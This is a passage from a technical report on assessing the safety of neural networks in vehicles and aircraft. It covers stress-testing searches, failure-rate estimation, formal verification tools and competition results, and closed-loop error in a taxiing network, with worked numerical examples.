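### A search that learned one opponent

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied AST to a simple rule-based collision-avoidance system for ships. When another ship is on a collision course, the system reduces the throttle to half and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. It responds to only one ship at a time, a weakness Sitorus and colleagues knew about. The only neural networks were in the search program, which steered two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each.

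Sitorus and colleagues trained a program that caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When they made the tested ship turn to port instead of starboard, the same program caused only 19 collisions. After they trained it further against both versions of the ship, it caused collisions in 55% of cases with either version.

A tester who had stopped at 19 might have concluded that turning to port was much safer. The later result suggests that the ship was about as easy to hit as before, and that the program had learned behavior that worked only against a starboard turn. Developers who reuse an old search on new software could easily make this mistake. Retraining is slow, and each training run in this study took about five to eight days on 64 processor cores.

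The 68% measures how vulnerable the ship is to opponents that try to intercept it. The program was rewarded for steering the other ships onto an interception course and penalised for abrupt changes of direction. The penalty makes their courses smoother but does not measure how real ships behave, so the collisions are not necessarily the most likely ones at sea. Sitorus and colleagues also tested the program on the same 100 situations they had trained it on, so the result only weakly supports their claim that it generalises to other traffic.

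None of these AST studies tested a neural network that makes safety decisions, but the method would work the same way on one because it needs only a simulator that accepts disturbances and returns the outcome. The evidence that AST finds rare failures is good, but it comes mainly from conventional systems, and a neural network's failures may be more scattered and harder to reach step by step.

### When a search finds nothing

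If a search finds no failure, the system may have none within reach, or the search may have missed one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which was true of the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which their search found no near collision.

A gradient-based search can miss the braking network's unsafe command. Suppose the search starts at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = x3 = 0.3 and repeatedly moves in the direction of the gradient, which is (1, 0, 0). It raises x1 to 1, reaches a command of 1 m/s² and stops, because small changes to x2 and x3 have no effect there. If it starts with x2 = x3 = 0.8 instead, it raises all three signals to 1 and finds the unsafe command of 4 m/s² in a few steps. The search gets stuck from half of all possible starting points. Ten random starts would all get stuck only about once in a thousand attempts, so restarting is an easy remedy here, but a large network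 may have far more places where the search gets stuck.

In one situation in the maritime study, the tested ship was much faster than the other two, and the two best learning algorithms found no collision. A third algorithm, which did worse on average, found one by taking a wider angle and then turning sharply. Without it, the testers might have counted that situation as safe.

Sitorus and colleagues write that a system is deemed safe if a finite search finds no failure, or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. Their own results are a good argument against the first criterion. A tester also cannot apply the 3/n rule to search runs, because the rule requires independent tests drawn from real use and the search program chooses each run based on earlier ones. Two thousand search runs that find no failure therefore do not quantify the failure rate.

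A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence that there are none if the tester can show that it would have found one. One way is to plant a known fault in the system, or go back to an older version with a known failure, and run the same search. If the search misses the known failure, finding no others is little evidence that the system has none.

### Estimating the rate

The share of searches that find a failure can be much higher than the system's failure rate. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18% of their two-aircraft searches. They also cite nearly 6 million randomly simulated encounters in which a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about once in 5,700 encounters, or 0.017%. The first figure is about a thousand times higher because each search made 2,000 directed attempts and counted as a success if at least one produced a near collision.

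Importance sampling can estimate the true rate from tests that deliberately concentrate on dangerous conditions. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q, which favours failures, instead of the operational profile p. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much more or less often it would occur in real use:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p̂ is the estimated failure probability, n is the number of tests, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes. If q makes an input 100 times as common as it is in real use, a failure on that input is given a weight of 1/100.

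For the braking network, the tester could sample only from a small box with x1 between 0.9 and 1 and both x2 and x3 between 29/30 and 1. The box has a volume of 1/9,000, so inputs inside it are 9,000 times as common as under the original distribution, and each failure has a weight of 1/9,000. The pyramid of unsafe commands fills one sixth of the box. In 600 tests, the tester should see about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100/600 × 1/9,000 = 1/54,000. This estimate would typically be off by about 9%. Plain random sampling would need roughly 6.5 million tests to be as accurate.

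The calculation is unbiased only if q covers every region where failures can occur. A box starting at x1 = 0.95 would have left out one eighth of the failures, and the estimate would settle 12.5% too low however many tests followed. If there were a second dangerous corner elsewhere, the box would miss it. Tests inside the box would not reveal either error, so a tester has to search widely before concentrating on the failures already found.

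### A neural runway detector

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used these ideas on a neural network. It processes pictures from a forward-facing camera and locates the runway, so that an autonomous aircraft can estimate its position while landing. A failure was a picture in which the network missed the runway. A flight simulator produced the pictures, and Moss and colleagues varied two conditions:

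| Condition | Range | Assumed operational profile |
|---|---|---|
| Glide slope, the angle of descent | 1 to 7 degrees | Normal, centred on 3 degrees, standard deviation 0.5 |
| Distance to the runway | 0.1 to 4 nautical miles | Shorter distances more likely |

The method fits a surrogate model to the results so far. For any untested combination of angle and distance, the surrogate predicts how likely the network is to fail and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round tests three new points: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. The method favours conditions that are common in real use, but for the first two kinds of point this preference fades over time so that the tests eventually cover the rest of the range.

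After 333 rounds, Moss and colleagues had tested 999 pictures, and the network had missed the runway in 571 of them. They then laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two conditions and used the surrogate to predict the result at every point, which takes far less computing than running the simulator. They estimated the failure probability as the share of the operational profile that falls on predicted failures. The estimate was 0.0058, or about 1 picture in 172, and it had stabilized after just over 400 tests.

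Plain random sampling would have produced only about six failures in 999 tests, which would put the rate between about 0.2% and 1.3%. That range is too wide for most decisions. The 571 failures also gave the developers many more examples to learn from.

The estimate depends on the surrogate being right at thousands of untested points. Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so Moss and colleagues checked the method on three mathematical problems with known answers, where its estimates were within 1% after 999 tests. A separate experiment on one of these problems, with two failure regions of different likelihood, shows why the method needs all three kinds of test point. When all 90 tests were used to refine boundaries, the average error was 94%, because the method tended to concentrate on one region and neglect the other. The average error was under 4% when the 90 tests were split among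 all three kinds.

Checking the detector itself would not be difficult if the simulator is reasonably fast. Ten thousand pictures drawn at random from the same profile should contain about 58 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within roughly 13%. A count far from 58 would show that the surrogate was inaccurate.

The 0.0058 is also a probability per picture, and an aircraft takes many pictures on one approach. Failing on one picture may be harmless if the next output is correct, but failing on every picture for ten seconds could be serious. Consecutive pictures look much alike, so failures probably come in runs, and the per-picture rate can't be converted into a rate per landing without simulating whole landings. The same applies to other closed-loop tasks, such as using a neural network to steer an aircraft along a taxiway.

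### The profile and the simulator

An estimated failure rate applies to a network under a particular operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs it receives in use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier's probability of failure per demand as the sum, over every input it misclassifies, of the probability that the input occurs in use. The error rate on a test set is a fair estimate of that sum only if the test set has the same mix of inputs as real use.

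For the braking network, changing the profile changes the answer enormously:

| How the signals occur in use | Probability of a command above 3.9 m/s² |
|---|---|
| Independent, all values equally likely | 1 in 54,000 |
| As above, but x2 and x3 always equal | 1 in 1,200 |
| Independent, with high values more common (density 2x) | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Independent, with low values more common (density 2 − 2x) | About 1 in 7.3 billion |

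The network and the limit are the same in every row. The second row is perhaps the most worrying, because each signal on its own looks exactly as it does in the first. An engineer who measured the signals separately and assumed they were independent would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 45. That mistake would be easy to make with two cameras on the same car, since they face the same fog and glare.

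Moss and colleagues assumed the runway detector's profile and stress that the estimate depends heavily on it. Suppose a detector failed only on approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees. If approach angles are normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 0.13% of approaches are that steep. With a standard deviation of 0.75, it is 2.3%, about 17 times as many. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the profile from recorded flights. Engineers can often do this after the tests, because a new profile changes only the weights given to the runs. They can reuse the same runs if those runs cover the conditions that have become more common.

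The simulator introduces errors that reweighting can't correct. The runway pictures were synthetic, and the tests did not vary roll angle, weather or time of day. A detector that missed every runway in heavy rain could still have had an estimated failure probability of 0.0058. Moss and colleagues suggest photographing real runways in a representative set of conditions that are safe to fly, then comparing the network's outputs on those photographs with its outputs on simulated images.

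Simulation errors can make failures look more or less common than they are. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated pilots did not react to the early warnings of nearby traffic that ACAS X gives before its advice. Real pilots do, so the sudden manoeuvres in some of the failures would be even rarer than in the model. But the simulated sensors had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed the advice, which both make the system look safer.

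The real failure rate is at least as high as the rate of failures from any single cause, including causes the simulator leaves out. If insects blind the camera on one flight in 1,000, the detector fails on at least one flight in 1,000, even if a simulation without insects gives a failure rate of one in a million.

### Very low failure rates

Some systems have to fail far less often than any of these examples. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is less than one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that an airliner meets this target would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

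Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic version of this argument in 1993, about conventional software. A long record without failure supports only a modest prediction. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After a failure-free year, the chance of another is therefore only 50%. They also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and redundant designs, and concluded that even in combination it could not show that a system meets the most demanding reliability targets.

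Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed, but at one failure per billion hours, small errors in the profile or the simulator matter much more than sampling error. A backup helps only if the two channels fail on different demands. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If half of each channel's failures come from situations that defeat both, they fail together about once in 2,000 demands. Zhao and colleagues warn of this dependence because a case that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other.

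The main reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that engineers usually have evidence from design, training and verification before the first operational test. Bayesian statistics represents this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. However, a complete prior is hard to justify, and Zhao and colleagues warn that one chosen for convenience can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic.

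They recommend conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some bound. The method then gives the result for the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

For conventional software, the partial belief may be that the program has no faults. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident of that, and the program then passes n tests. Even under the least favourable prior, the chance that it passes another n is at least 97%, compared with 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. The chance is higher because the program may have no faults, in which case it will never fail. But a single failure would show that the program has a fault, and the assessor could no longer use this argument.

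It is much less plausible that a neural network is perfect. Zhao and colleagues point out that some error may be unavoidable, for example when people disagree about the right label for an image. They therefore divide a network's error into this irreducible part and two parts that better design and training could in principle remove. An assessor might reasonably have some confidence that the two removable parts are zero, but the irreducible part would still keep the failure probability above zero.

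A belief in a small bound is more realistic. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and the requirement is a larger value, r. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above r. After n passes, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n]

With ε = 1 in 100,000 and r = 1 in 10,000, the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on θ:

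| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 3/n rule, no prior | 30,000 |

The two kinds of 95% confidence have slightly different meanings, but comparing them is still useful. Strong prior evidence reduces the amount of testing needed by almost three quarters, while weak prior evidence doesn't reduce it at all, because the method uses the worst case for anything the assessor doesn't specify.

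The saving is also far too small for the most demanding targets. If r is one failure per billion hours and ε is a tenth of that, about 830 million hours of testing are still needed, even at 90% prior confidence. An assessor could claim 95% confidence after a practical amount of testing only by starting very close to 95%, so the tests would add almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion therefore still holds for rates that low, but conservative inference is a real improvement for a target such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

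It also makes much of the argument depend on θ. Zhao and colleagues propose deriving θ from work done during development, including formal verification of the network's robustness, but they present their framework as a first attempt with open problems. It is hard to say why a given set of proofs and reviews should justify 90% confidence instead of 70%, and by the table's formula that difference changes the number of tests needed by about 15,000.

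The published theorems also assume that tests are independent and that neither the network nor its operational profile changes. Zhao and colleagues expect dependence between tests to have little effect when failures are rare, but call for further study. They regard a changing profile as a major challenge for any argument based on operating experience. For example, if a car passes thousands of tests in a dry city, those results are weaker evidence of its reliability once its owner moves to the coast.

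## Can a limit on sensitivity be proved?

A test covers only the inputs that someone runs, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, however rarely each one occurs. To limit the sensitivity of a network f around an input x, an engineer chooses a radius r and a tolerance δ, then tries to prove that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in which each input is within r of its value in x

The inputs x′ that meet this condition fill a box around x. For a classifier, the property is usually that the network assigns the same class to every input in the box.

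A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, may prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in the box that breaks the limit. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The verifier may also reach no result, because it runs out of time or its estimates are too rough. Failing to reach a result is not evidence for or against the property.

### Interval propagation

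The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each layer takes the lowest and highest values its inputs can have and computes the lowest and highest values of its outputs. For the braking network around (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), the ranges are:

| Quantity | Inputs move by up to 0.1 | Inputs move by up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| x2 and x3, each | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
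| z = x2 + x3 − 1 | −0.6 to −0.2 | −0.9 to 0.1 |
| Second neuron, max(0, z) | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| y | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 1.05 |

When r = 0.1, the second neuron stays off throughout the box, so x2 and x3 provably have no effect and y changes by at most 0.1 m/s². The gradient for x2 and x3 was also zero, but it was computed only at one point. The proof that they have no effect covers the whole box and would still hold at r = 0.2, where the sum of x2 and x3 can reach 1 but not exceed it.

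At r = 0.25, the second neuron can turn on. If the tolerance is 0.5 m/s², the input (0.75, 0.55, 0.55) is a counterexample, because it raises y from 0.5 to 1.05.

Both output ranges are exact because raising a signal never lowers y, so the top corner of the box gives the highest command and the bottom corner the lowest. In most networks, interval propagation gives ranges that are too wide. For example, a network that computes max(0, x1) − max(0, x1), with x1 between 0 and 1, always outputs 0. Interval propagation does not track that both neurons depend on the same input, so it gives each a range of 0 to 1 and their difference a range of −1 to 1. It therefore cannot confirm that the network meets a tolerance of 0.5, even though the output never changes. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

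### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear bound propagation reduces the problem by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. In the last example, x1 is never negative, so each neuron's output is x1, and x1 − x1 = 0.

It is harder if a neuron may be either on or off. Suppose the network computes max(0, z) − max(0, z), with z between −1 and 1. The method encloses max(0, z) between two straight lines. The upper line is (z + 1)/2, and the lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The difference between the two neurons is then at most

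(z + 1)/2 − αz

With α = 0, this can reach 1, which is no better than interval propagation. With α = 1/2, it is 1/2 for every z, so the output provably lies between −0.5 and 0.5. CROWN is a well-known method of this type, and its extension α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

Branch and bound can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem. Here, it can split the range of z at 0. Both neurons output z when z is at least 0, and both output 0 when z is at most 0, so their difference, which is the output, is exactly 0 in either case. In a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for each part of the problem, sets aside the parts that already satisfy the property and splits the rest. It can split either the range of an input or the on and off states of a neuron.

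The number of parts can grow very quickly. Fifty neurons that could each be on or off have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Branch and bound is practical only when the bounds are good enough to check most of these combinations in large groups.

### Exact solvers

Interval and linear bounds are incomplete methods, meaning they may fail to prove a true property. A complete method settles every case if it has enough time. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, and so can two methods that pass the problem to a general-purpose solver.

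One of them writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU receives a sum z between a negative number l and a positive number u. The engineer adds a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and requires the neuron's output a to satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ub, a ≤ z − l(1 − b)

These constraints force a to be 0 when b = 0 and to equal z when b = 1. For the braking network at r = 0.25, l is −0.9 and u is 0.1. The solver then maximizes x1 + 3a. The highest value is 0.75 with the neuron off and 1.05 with it on, so the maximum is 1.05. A neuron that can't change state in the box doesn't need b, so engineers usually run a fast bounding method first to find such neurons.

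The other method uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. The engineer gives the solver statements that describe the network and the box, plus the statement that the output breaks the limit. Any values that make all the statements true are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no such values exist, it has proved the property.

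### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits sensitivity everywhere at once. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the network if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × (the largest change in any one input)

The steepest slopes of the braking network are 1, 3 and 3, so L = 7. If each signal changes by at most 0.1, the command can't change by more than 0.7 m/s², whatever the signals' starting values. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) this bound is seven times the true maximum change of 0.1, because L is based on the steepest part of the network.

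The same constant gives a safe distance. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) the command is 3.4 m/s² below the 3.9 limit, so it stays safe as long as no signal moves by 3.4/7 = 0.49 or more. The true distance is 0.68.

Finding the smallest valid L is hard for a large network, so engineers often calculate a limit for each layer and multiply the limits. In the braking network, the first layer can at most double the largest change, since x2 and x3 may both move, and the output layer can multiply it by at most 1 + 3 = 4. The product is 8, which is close to 7. However, if the limits for ten layers were each 50% too high, their product would be about 58 times too high, which is valid but probably useless.

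### From Reluplex to current tools

The best-known early test of formal verification used neural networks built to imitate the tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver adapted to ReLU networks, and applied it to 45 of these networks. Each had five inputs describing the aircraft's positions and movements, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs that determined which turn to advise.

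Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The competition still uses these networks, with 186 combinations of network and property. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. Part of the improvement may be specific to these tasks, since developers have had years to practise on them.

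The table shows results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Parameters are a network's weights and constants.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
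| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier solved every task for VGG16, although some allowed only a single pixel to change. It reached no result on 39% of the tasks for vision transformers, even though VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. Transformers contain several kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes tasks that a basic bounding method could solve.

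Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but accuracy may suffer. One benchmark includes networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. A verifier could prove that its answer would stay correct for 66.0% of the test images if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image but reached no result on about 5% of 60,000 tasks across six networks.

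### Can the verifier itself be wrong?

Verifiers may contain bugs. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Another tool, SobolBox, may report that a property holds after sampling the network's outputs and searching for their extremes. Its developer describes such verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, so they are not proofs.

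A false proof is much harder to detect than a false counterexample. The organisers rejected a claimed proof when another tool produced a valid counterexample, but on many tasks nobody knows the right answer. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may be correct, but it made ten errors on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers warn that these tasks may not expose false proofs, because the designers filtered out most of the cases with known counterexamples.

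Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Until then, running two independently developed verifiers on a safety-critical network is a sensible precaution, though it won't help if both make the same mistake about how the network computes its output.

### Bearings

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) describes how they combined formal and statistical methods to check whether the network was stable and robust and behaved as intended. They concluded that the methods could support certification but that the tools needed further work to handle networks with many inputs.

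Collins has also given the verification competition three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings over time. They have 400 to 800 inputs and up to 262,000 parameters. The competition checks three kinds of property:

| Property | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|
| Robustness | The estimate stays within a limit when 2 to 16 inputs change by between 5% and 40% |
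| Monotonicity | The estimate moves only in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20% |
| If-then | The estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges |

A network that gave the same output for every input would pass the robustness check. Monotonicity and if-then properties can require the network to respond correctly to informative changes in its inputs, such as readings that indicate wear.

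In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 tasks for these networks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The tools' agreement on every task is encouraging for networks of this size. Each counterexample also gives the developers a specific input to investigate.

### Aircraft stresses

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) describes the verification of prototype networks at Airbus. The networks replace a slow engineering simulation, taking 216 loads on an aircraft and predicting 81 stresses in its structure. Airbus wants to use such predictions to base maintenance on each aircraft's own history instead of worst-case assumptions for the whole fleet.

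Ducoffe and colleagues checked a limit on sensitivity around each of 1,000 test points representative of the intended use. When every load varied by up to 5% of its value, each of the 81 predicted stresses had to stay within 5% of its original value, or within 1 unit if the original prediction was no larger than 10.

Three methods ran one after another, with the slowest last. A gradient-based attack first looked for counterexamples. CROWN then tried to prove the property at the points where the attack found none, and an MILP solver handled the points that were still undecided. The table gives the results for two networks trained for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data.

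| Result | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample found by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the MILP solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three methods | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the MILP solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Combining the methods was 16 times as fast as using only the MILP solver for the first network and about three times as fast for the second. For the second network, the solver spent 307 of the 320 seconds on 23 points, or about 13 seconds per point, compared with a few thousandths of a second for CROWN. The last few points are therefore likely to take most of the time.

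The attack found every violation, so the proofs didn't reveal any new failures. But the proofs were needed to confirm that the attack had missed none. Airbus had previously checked stability by randomly sampling loads around each point, which took a lot of computing and could not rule out a violation between samples.

Longer training did not make the networks more stable, and it made the remaining points slower to verify. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that developers should include stability in the training objective. They also suggest considering looser limits, which raises the question of whether the requirement was right.

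Suppose two loads act against each other, so the stress is their difference. If they contribute 100 and 80 units, the stress is 20. Raising the first by 5% and lowering the second by 5% gives 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 9 units. The property allows a change of only 1 unit, so a network that predicted the stress perfectly would violate it. Engineers could check whether this explains some of the 442 counterexamples by running the original simulation with the same loads.

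### Noise at a single input

A proof can also cover changes to one input while the others stay fixed. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) presents a tool that analyses the sensitivity of individual inputs and the largest amount of noise that leaves a classification unchanged. The tool uses model checking, which represents the network as a set of states and explores all the states it can reach. It also collects many counterexamples automatically. If most of them involve an increase in the same input, for example, the network is probably sensitive to increases in that input.

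The number of states can easily become unmanageable, so the tool merges states and divides the input range into smaller segments. Naseer and colleagues report that it is up to 8,000 times as fast as their previous tool, which worked only on very small networks, and can handle networks with about 80 times as many parameters. Their tests included the ACAS Xu networks and networks trained on healthcare data.

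Proofs about changes to single inputs do not prove a limit for several inputs changing together, because they miss interactions, just as one-at-a-time tests do. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), raising either x2 or x3 alone by 0.4 does not change the braking command, but raising both by 0.4 increases it by 1.2 m/s².

### Haze, blur and camera movement

The main objection to these proofs is that the boxes are too small and the wrong shape. Fog and glare change thousands of pixels together, often by large amounts, while a typical proof lets each pixel vary independently by a few levels of brightness. White haze that brightens a black pixel by 10% of the full range changes it by about 25/255, or about three times the larger change in the CIFAR-10 tests.

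Making the box larger doesn't solve the problem. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. White haze of 50% moves a black pixel by 0.5, so a box that includes the hazy image must have an r of at least 0.5. But a box that size around any image also contains a uniformly grey image, in which no classifier could recognise a road sign.

DeepCert, a method by Colin Paterson and colleagues, addresses this objection by verifying image classifiers against haze, blur and changes in contrast instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. A simple formula for haze moves every pixel value pᵢ towards the haze colour c by the same fraction ε:

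pᵢ′ = (1 − ε)pᵢ + εc

The original image and c are fixed, so ε is the only unknown. An engineer can add this formula to the front of the network as an extra layer and use a verifier to check every ε from 0 to 0.5. The images then form a line instead of a box, and the line can extend far from the original image without including the grey picture.

Suppose fog moves each of the braking network's three signals a fraction ε of the way to 1. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), x1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε, while x2 and x3 each become 0.3 + 0.7ε. The second neuron stays off until ε reaches 2/7, so the command provably stays between 0.5 and 0.64 m/s² for any fog up to 28%. A box just large enough to contain the same signals (r = 0.2) gives a wider range of 0.3 to 0.7 m/s².

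Other kinds of realistic change are harder to express as a formula. One competition benchmark joins the classifier to a second neural network that has learned to slant handwritten digits. The best tools proved 64 of its 72 tasks and found counterexamples for the other eight. The proofs cover only the slanted digits that the second network can produce.

Another benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 tasks, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than the vibration of a camera on a moving car. The benchmark takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and lets every pixel vary independently between them. The resulting set of images includes many that no camera movement could produce, which may be one reason the movements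 have to be so small.

DeepCert is a good answer to the objection about shape and size, but its proof doesn't cover real fog if the formula is unrealistic. Engineers would therefore need to compare the fog the formula produces with real recordings, as they would for artificial fog in a stress test.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof holds only for inputs in the stated set. In the braking network, a box with r = 0.1 covers 0.8% of the input space, so 125 boxes would fill it. With 216 inputs, as in the Airbus networks, a box covering one fifth of every input's range would fill about one part in 10¹⁵¹ of the space. Real loads occupy a small part of that space, but proofs around 1,000 test points still can't cover every combination an aircraft might meet.

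A proof can cover a whole operating range when the network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover regions of aircraft positions and speeds instead of small boxes around recorded examples. Another competition benchmark covers the entire bounded state space of several control tasks, each with two to six variables, and three tools solved all 12 of its cases. For camera images, even describing the set of all realistic inputs is an unsolved problem.

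A proof of stability also doesn't show that the output is correct. The braking command provably stays between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s² throughout the box around (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), but if those signals come from a pedestrian in the road, the car needs to brake much harder. The proof would then guarantee that the network brakes too gently for every input in the box.

Finally, the network in the car may not compute exactly the function the verifier analysed. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different processors or software may round differently. The competition's organisers therefore fix the software version they use to check counterexamples. They count a counterexample separately if the output satisfies the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001. PyRAT, which came third, allows for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

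Small differences between the verified network and the one in the car matter most when a proof has no margin. If x1 never exceeds 0.9, the braking network's command provably never exceeds 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 m/s², which is exactly the limit. But if the car's chip stores weights less precisely and rounds the 3 to 3.02, the command can reach 3.92 m/s². Engineers can verify the rounded network or prove a stricter limit, such as 3.8 m/s², that leaves room for the largest rounding error they expect.

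## Does a sensitive network make an unsafe system?

A limit on a network's sensitivity is useful only if engineers know how much error the rest of the system can tolerate. In a closed loop, that amount depends on how long an error lasts and whether it stays in the same direction.

### The same error in a steering loop

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline once a second, and the steering removes 20% of the estimated distance before the next estimate. If p is the true distance in metres and e is the network's error, then

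next p = p − 0.2(p + e) = 0.8p − 0.2e

The table shows what three patterns of error do to an aircraft that starts on the centreline.

| Error in the estimate | Average error over 10 s | Distance off after 10 s | Largest distance off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, to a random side each second | 1 m | Typically 0.33 m | Always under 1 m |
| 1 m, always to the same side | 1 m | 0.89 m | Approaches 1 m |
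| 5 m in the first second, then none | 0.5 m | 0.13 m | 1 m |

Random errors partly cancel, because the aircraft keeps 80% of its old displacement while each new error moves it 0.2 m to one side or the other. The variance V of the displacement settles where V = 0.64V + 0.04, which gives V = 1/9 and a typical displacement of 1/3 m. A constant error shifts the steering target, so the aircraft settles 1 m off. Using the median of the last three estimates would remove the effect of the single 5 m error but not that of the constant error.

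Testing the network alone would miss all this. The first two patterns have the same average error, and the third looks the most dangerous because its worst error is the largest.

A constant error is worse still if nothing in the loop corrects for it. If the aircraft steered only by its estimated heading, a constant 1-degree error at 5 m/s would carry it sideways 9 cm a second, or 10 m in just under two minutes.

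### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera on an aircraft's right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the whole control loop in the X-Plane flight simulator. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates simulated tests from a description of the conditions, to vary the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, the amount of rain, the type of cloud (out of six), and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because some runs started up to 8 m away, Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within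 1.5 m and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The starting headings were up to 30 degrees off and every starting position was equally likely, so these are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing.

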